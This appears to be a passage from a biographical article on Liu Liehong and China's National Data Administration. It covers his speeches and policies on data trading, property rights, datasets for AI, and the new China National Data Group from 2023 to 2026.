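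On 10 November 2023, Liu gave what the newsletter Geopolitechs called his first public speech as head, at the launch of a pilot zone in Beijing for the "basic system" of data, meaning its rules and institutions. China Daily's *Beijing builds data infrastructure pilot zone* (2023) translated the phrase as "infrastructure", which makes it sound like a construction project. The zone covers 68 square kilometres. Its planners wanted it to hold 80 petabytes of high-value data by 2025 and 100 by 2030, and data transactions to double from 5 billion to 10 billion yuan over the same period. They evidently expected the value of transactions to grow faster than the amount of data.

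Liu set out three priorities for Beijing:

- **Property rights.** He wanted the city to test the separation of three rights: to hold data, to process and use it, and to run products made from it. The English versions of the speech call the first right "ownership", but the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission points out that Chinese policy avoids settling who owns data. Under this scheme the Shandong hospital could hold its records while another company cleaned them and sold the result.
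- **Trading.** Beijing was to build on its existing data exchange and improve services such as valuation, registration, settlement and legal advice. Liu said the NDA was drafting guidance on trading for the whole country.
- **Infrastructure.** Here he did mean technology, including privacy computing, blockchain and "data spaces", shared systems in which organisations exchange data under agreed rules. Their purpose was to let data move securely enough for its holders to trust the system.

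The guidance on trading was the only document he said the NDA was preparing. In most of the rest of the speech, he listed things he hoped the city would try with the agency's support. Fan (2023) reported the speech in much the same terms in *Beijing to step up efforts in data management sector*.

AI does not appear in the translated speech, although analysts quoted in The Star's *China launches new data agency as ambitions in AI and digital economy* (2023) considered AI's rapid growth a key reason for creating the agency. Liu did mention AI in his 23 November speech at a trade fair in Hangzhou, saying that data infrastructure should make full use of the latest large AI models. Most of that speech explained what data infrastructure is and does. He also cited a preliminary industry estimate that this infrastructure would attract about 400 billion yuan a year in direct investment, or some 2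 trillion yuan over five years.

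## In office: data policy and public statements on AI, 2024 to 2026

The National Data Administration and 16 other government bodies issued the *Three-Year Action Plan for "Data Factor of Production ×"* at the end of 2023, two months after the NDA opened. The plan covers 2024 to 2026 and aims to make data easier to obtain in fields such as manufacturing, farming, finance and healthcare, partly so that companies can train AI models for those industries.

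### 2024: five tasks

Liu set out his programme at the China Development Forum in Beijing on 25 March 2024. According to the China Development Research Foundation, he began with statistics, including that China had 3.377 million 5G base stations at the end of 2023, about four times the number he had announced as vice-minister in May 2021. He mentioned AI mainly as an example of how data could be used. He said that China had more than 100 AI models with over a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

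He then listed five tasks for the agency:

- write rules on property rights, trading, the division of revenue, and security
- get more data into use, starting with data held by public bodies
- link the country's computing centres into one system and build infrastructure for exchanging data
- help data companies to grow
- combine development with security, including in transfers of data abroad

Liu said that China's data market was still at an early stage. He promised to help the finance ministry with problems in companies' new practice of recording data as an asset on their balance sheets. He also welcomed new rules on data exports, which exempted cross-border deliveries and payments and made security assessments valid for longer. The CAC, rather than Liu's agency, was still responsible for data exports.

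In July 2024 Liu again promised to speed up work on the four sets of rules, according to China Daily's *Measures to unleash value of data resources* (2024).

### 2025: documents and market figures

According to the Fujian government, Liu said before the April 2025 Digital China Summit that 21 policy documents on those four subjects had come out since 2024. He did not say how many the NDA had produced alone, and it issues many documents jointly with other bodies.

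Under the rules on public data, a government can authorise an operator to clean its data and supply it to others. Beijing News explains that the operator must supply the data free for public administration and welfare, but may charge businesses a fee that covers costs and a reasonable profit, up to a ceiling. The operator may not develop further products from the public data it supplies, which leaves that business to other companies.

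At the same event, Liu put the value of data transactions in 2024 at more than 160 billion yuan, up over 30% from the previous year. On 14 August 2025, at a press conference on the five-year plan for 2021–2025, he said the data industry had reached 5.86 trillion yuan by the end of 2024, 117% more than at the end of 2020, Xinhua reported. That is average growth of about 21% a year.

The larger figure covers a whole industry of more than 400,000 companies. Data transactions came to 160 billion yuan, less than 3% of that total, but this figure is more relevant to the policy of pricing and trading data.

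In December 2025, Liu promised further work up to 2030 on property rights and the division of benefits, according to Xinhua's *China to further propel its digital push over next 5 years* (2025). Later that month he presented the work report at the annual national data meeting. The meeting named 2026 the "Year of Data Value Release" and set eight priorities, according to SESEC's *China Sets 2026 Key Work Agenda at National Data Working Meeting*. One was to support AI with high-quality datasets, the agency's term for data collected, cleaned and labelled for use in AI models.

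### 2026: tokens, datasets and robots

AI featured much more in Liu's speeches in 2026. On 23 March he told the China Development Forum that Chinese companies were "accelerating the deployment of AI agents", programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to Trivium China's *Liu Liehong talks up China's AI surge* (2026), he also said that China was using more than 140 trillion tokens a day, tokens being the small units of text or other data that a model processes. That is roughly 100,000 a day for every person in China.

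The token figures are good evidence that people and companies were using AI heavily. They are weaker evidence of the value of the results, because an agent that takes many steps over a task uses far more tokens than a chatbot that answers at once.

The agency also announced in March that China had more than 100,000 high-quality datasets at the end of 2025, together about 310 times the size of the National Library of China's digital holdings. By the end of the first quarter, there were over 116,000 datasets totaling more than 960 petabytes, according to Xinhua's *National Data Administration* (2026). The average dataset was about 8 terabytes, which would fit on one large hard disk.

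On 31 May, at the World Intelligence Expo, Liu spoke about data for "embodied intelligence", which mostly means robots. He said that robots need several kinds of training data, including images, sound and touch, to adapt to real environments. He also asked factories to collect data from production lines and quality inspections, and said that scientific research needs especially accurate data.

The speech previewed an agency plan built around six "actions", including more data labelling and better data quality. The agency had published a draft on 15 April and allowed a week for comments, and the final version followed on 8 June. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the draft as *Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026). In its introduction, CSET describes data as a growing bottleneck for Chinese AI, particularly for systems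 that act in the physical world.

Liu returned to the subject of robots on 10 September, when he chaired a meeting with research institutes and companies including the retailer JD.com. According to National Business Daily, the agency promised to work on data standards for robots "at an appropriate time" and to guide local authorities to proceed in an orderly way. It did not set a date or announce any funding.

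### Shared meaning instead of one format

Liu made his most detailed technical argument on 3 July, at the Global Digital Economy Conference in Beijing. Every ministry, hospital and company stores its records differently, which has long made data hard to share. The usual solution has been to make everybody adopt one format. Liu called this very expensive and inefficient, and unrealistic in many fields, National Business Daily reported. He proposed that organisations keep their own formats and agree on what the contents mean.

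Two imaginary hospitals show how this could work. Both measure the same patient's blood sugar before breakfast, but they record it differently:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the test | GLU-F | Fasting blood sugar |
| Result | 99 | 5.5 |
| Unit | milligrams per decilitre | millimoles per litre |

A computer that compared the two results directly would find a huge difference. Under Liu's approach, it would go through these steps:

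1. Each hospital attaches metadata, or data about the data, to its result. The metadata states the substance, the unit and whether the patient had fasted.
2. A mapping links both local names to one shared concept, "fasting blood glucose".
3. A conversion rule tells the computer to divide Hospital A's figure by 18, which gives 5.5.
4. A doctor or an AI model asks for the patient's fasting blood glucose and gets matching answers from both hospitals.

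Neither hospital has to rebuild its database or convert its old records. The shared concept also saves work as more hospitals join. One hundred hospitals would need 4,950 mappings to match their records with each other's directly, but only 100 to match them to a common list of concepts.

Liu gave no estimate of the savings, and the method requires people to write the mappings and update them whenever a hospital changes its codes. A mapping also can't supply missing information. If Hospital A never recorded whether the patient had fasted, its result may not be comparable.

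The approach still requires national standards. Liu promised standards for metadata and the interfaces between systems, and for the format, quality testing and labelling of high-quality datasets. The format standard is compatible with his argument because it would apply to datasets prepared for AI, and the hospital could still store its original records as before.

Liu praised Beijing's hospitals for their success in sharing medical data. The city has a common cloud platform for medical images, so patients no longer have to carry films between hospitals. He said this had saved more than 150 million yuan in printing costs in 2025. Beijing Daily reported that he had seen the work on a visit on 2 June, when officials told him they were extending the platform to all community health centres. The example supports sharing in general more than his argument about formats, since Beijing built one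 common platform.

### The "531" system and the data flywheel

In the same speech Liu said that the "531" work system had produced basic solutions to the problems of scattered data and inconsistent standards. Three days later the agency's spokesperson, Luan Jie, used "531" to refer to the agency's whole set of policies on allocating data through the market, and said that new guidance on registering property rights added to that set, Beijing News reported. Neither official explained what the digits stand for.

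According to the agency's summary of the speech, published by Yicai, Liu divided the agency's work for AI into three parts: supplying industry datasets, adapting the rules so that data can circulate, and putting models and data to use together. His main claim about AI was that good data improves models and that using the models produces more data, which can improve them again. He calls this cycle the "data flywheel".

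For example, a factory could train a model on photographs of faulty parts, have inspectors correct the model's mistakes, and use the corrections to train the next version. If nobody checks the model's output, the factory gets more data, but the quality doesn't improve. The flywheel also depends on the property rights that the agency is still trying to settle, because the company that runs the model needs permission to reuse the data its customers' work produces.

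### Security and AI risk

When Liu talks about security, he usually means data security. In March 2024 he spoke of protecting personal information and of privacy computing, which he had also discussed in his first speeches at the agency. An account published by Yicai of his August 2026 visit to Guizhou province praises local officials for balancing data development with security, a standard phrase in Chinese policy.

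He does not appear to have said anything in public about AI systems escaping human control, their use in serious attacks, or when a human should have the final decision. Most reports of his speeches are short summaries, so he may have mentioned these subjects in remarks that went unreported, but they are clearly not among his regular themes. He has little reason to raise them as head of the NDA, since its task is to get data into use.

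On 3 November 2026, Luan said the National Data Administration would explore new ways to govern the data security problems that arise when AI uses data, according to The Paper. On 26 November, the agency published draft rules containing 12 measures on data for AI. Xinhua reported that the draft encourages AI companies to pay for data, sets out how to assign responsibility when data changes hands, and calls for a mechanism to control risks from AI companies' output.

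The last measure may mainly address a narrow concern, such as a model revealing the data it learned from, because it appears beside measures on payment and on the relationship between those who process data and those they hire. It could also be read as a step towards regulating AI models. The draft is the agency's, and Xinhua's report does not mention Liu.

### Outside assessments

Researchers have been less positive than the agency about data trading. In *Research on the Evolution of Data Factor Trading Policy in China* (2026), Du and Feng examined 148 policies from the State Council and ministries. They found that legislation lagged behind, responsibility often lay with the wrong bodies, and many policies copied earlier ones. They submitted the paper in August 2024, so their criticism applies mostly to policies that Liu inherited or issued in his first months.

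*Framework and Pathway for the Construction of a Unified Data-Element Market in China* (Chen, Xiao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) identifies problems with institutions, infrastructure, technical services and standards. Beijing News quoted Shan Zhiguang and Zhao Wenjing, two researchers at the State Information Center, as saying that regions have different infrastructure standards, interfaces and security requirements, which makes it more expensive to move data between them. Shared definitions would solve only part of this problem, since two systems can use the same definitions for blood test results and still be unable to connect.

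The agency does not seem to have answered these complaints directly, but several of its measures address them. Under a 2026 policy, local governments must not obstruct the movement of data between regions. The policy also limits the number of data exchanges and provides for mergers, which suggests the government thinks there are too many. On 3 November Luan said the agency was drafting a main policy document for a single national data market, according to Yicai.

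The agency's most visible progress has been on data property rights. In March 2026 Liu promised to speed up a national registration system, and in early July the agency issued trial guidance. An applicant describes the data and shows where it came from. The registering body checks this and publishes the claim so that others can object. If the claim stands, the body issues a certificate, Xinhua reported. A company that buys hospital records, for example, could then show an investor that it has the right to use them.

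The system began trial operation in the autumn with three exchanges, in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, and a first batch of 56 certificates, according to People's Daily. The agency turned Liu's promise into a working system in about eight months, but 56 certificates are too few to show whether registration makes trading easier. The exchanges that check the claims may also profit from trade in the same data, which would be a conflict of interest.

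Dataset quality is harder to judge. In a People's Daily commentary of November 2026, Wang Qingfeng wrote that high-quality data was short in both quantity and quality, and that there was no proper mechanism for pricing it or dividing the revenue. People's Daily is the Communist Party's newspaper, so the criticism probably reflects a view that officials accept. The national standard for testing dataset quality was still to come when Liu spoke in July, so the agency had counted more than 116,000 "high-quality" datasets without a common test.

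The agency's public catalogue, a national platform for datasets that opened for trial on 29 April 2026, listed 1,350 datasets by 31 May, about 1% of the official total. The platform was only a month old, and companies may have good reasons not to list their data, but outsiders could examine very few of the datasets counted.

The division of work with other regulators also remains partly unclear. *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction*, a plan by three government bodies that CSET has translated, would make most of China's public, corporate and personal data findable through one catalogue by 2029. CSET notes that the plan does not name the ministries that will carry it out or enforce it. Construction of the catalogue is not due to start until 2027, which leaves some time to assign these roles.

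### China National Data Group

On 20 October 2026 the government opened China National Data Group, a central state-owned enterprise that develops and sells data services. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, who had also attended the NDA's opening, told it to build data infrastructure and make breakthroughs in key technologies, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier attends inauguration of state-owned enterprise focused on data* (2026). The group is based in Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing. Its shareholders are the central government, the Xiong'an authorities, the three large state telecom operators and two electricity grid companies, according to China Daily's *New data group to boost digital economy, AI* (2026).

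The agency makes the rules and coordinates policy, while the group does business under those rules. SASAC, not the NDA, holds the state's stake in the group, but the agency now has a national company that can build the systems it plans. Previously, it had to rely on other ministries, local governments and companies with different priorities.

The agency and the group have close personnel ties. The group's general manager, Chen Ronghui, was one of Liu's deputies and was still presenting the agency's public data policy at a press conference on 25 August, eight weeks before the group opened. Its chairman, Jian Qin, had been general manager of China Unicom, which Liu once chaired and which is now a shareholder in the group. Such moves are normal in the Chinese state sector, and they provide the group with managers who know the rules well. They may also make it harder for the agency to treat the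 group like any other company, for instance when a smaller competitor complains about access to public data.

Several provinces already have their own data groups, and the government has not said how the national company will share the work with them. In Jiangsu, the provincial group runs a secure site where about 80 companies have developed 242 products from public data. Beijing News asked whether the national company would reuse such systems, and wrote that the answer would have to come from individual projects.

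### Harbin, November 2026

Liu visited Harbin, in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang, on 25 and 26 November 2026, his latest confirmed activity. Yicai gave his titles as head of the NDA and secretary of its Party leadership group, which takes the agency's main decisions. The most recent source for his membership of the NDRC's Party leadership group is Xinhua's report of the August 2025 press conference.

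He visited universities, a farm information company, a veterinary institute and the centre that runs the province's digital government services, and asked for suggestions on data policy. He also went to China Mobile's computing centre, which has 18,000 Chinese-made AI chips, according to Heilongjiang Daily. Cold weather lets the centre cool its servers with outside air for 157 days a year. The newspaper reported that Harbin had gathered more than 120 billion public data records and built 15 high-quality, industry-specific datasets.
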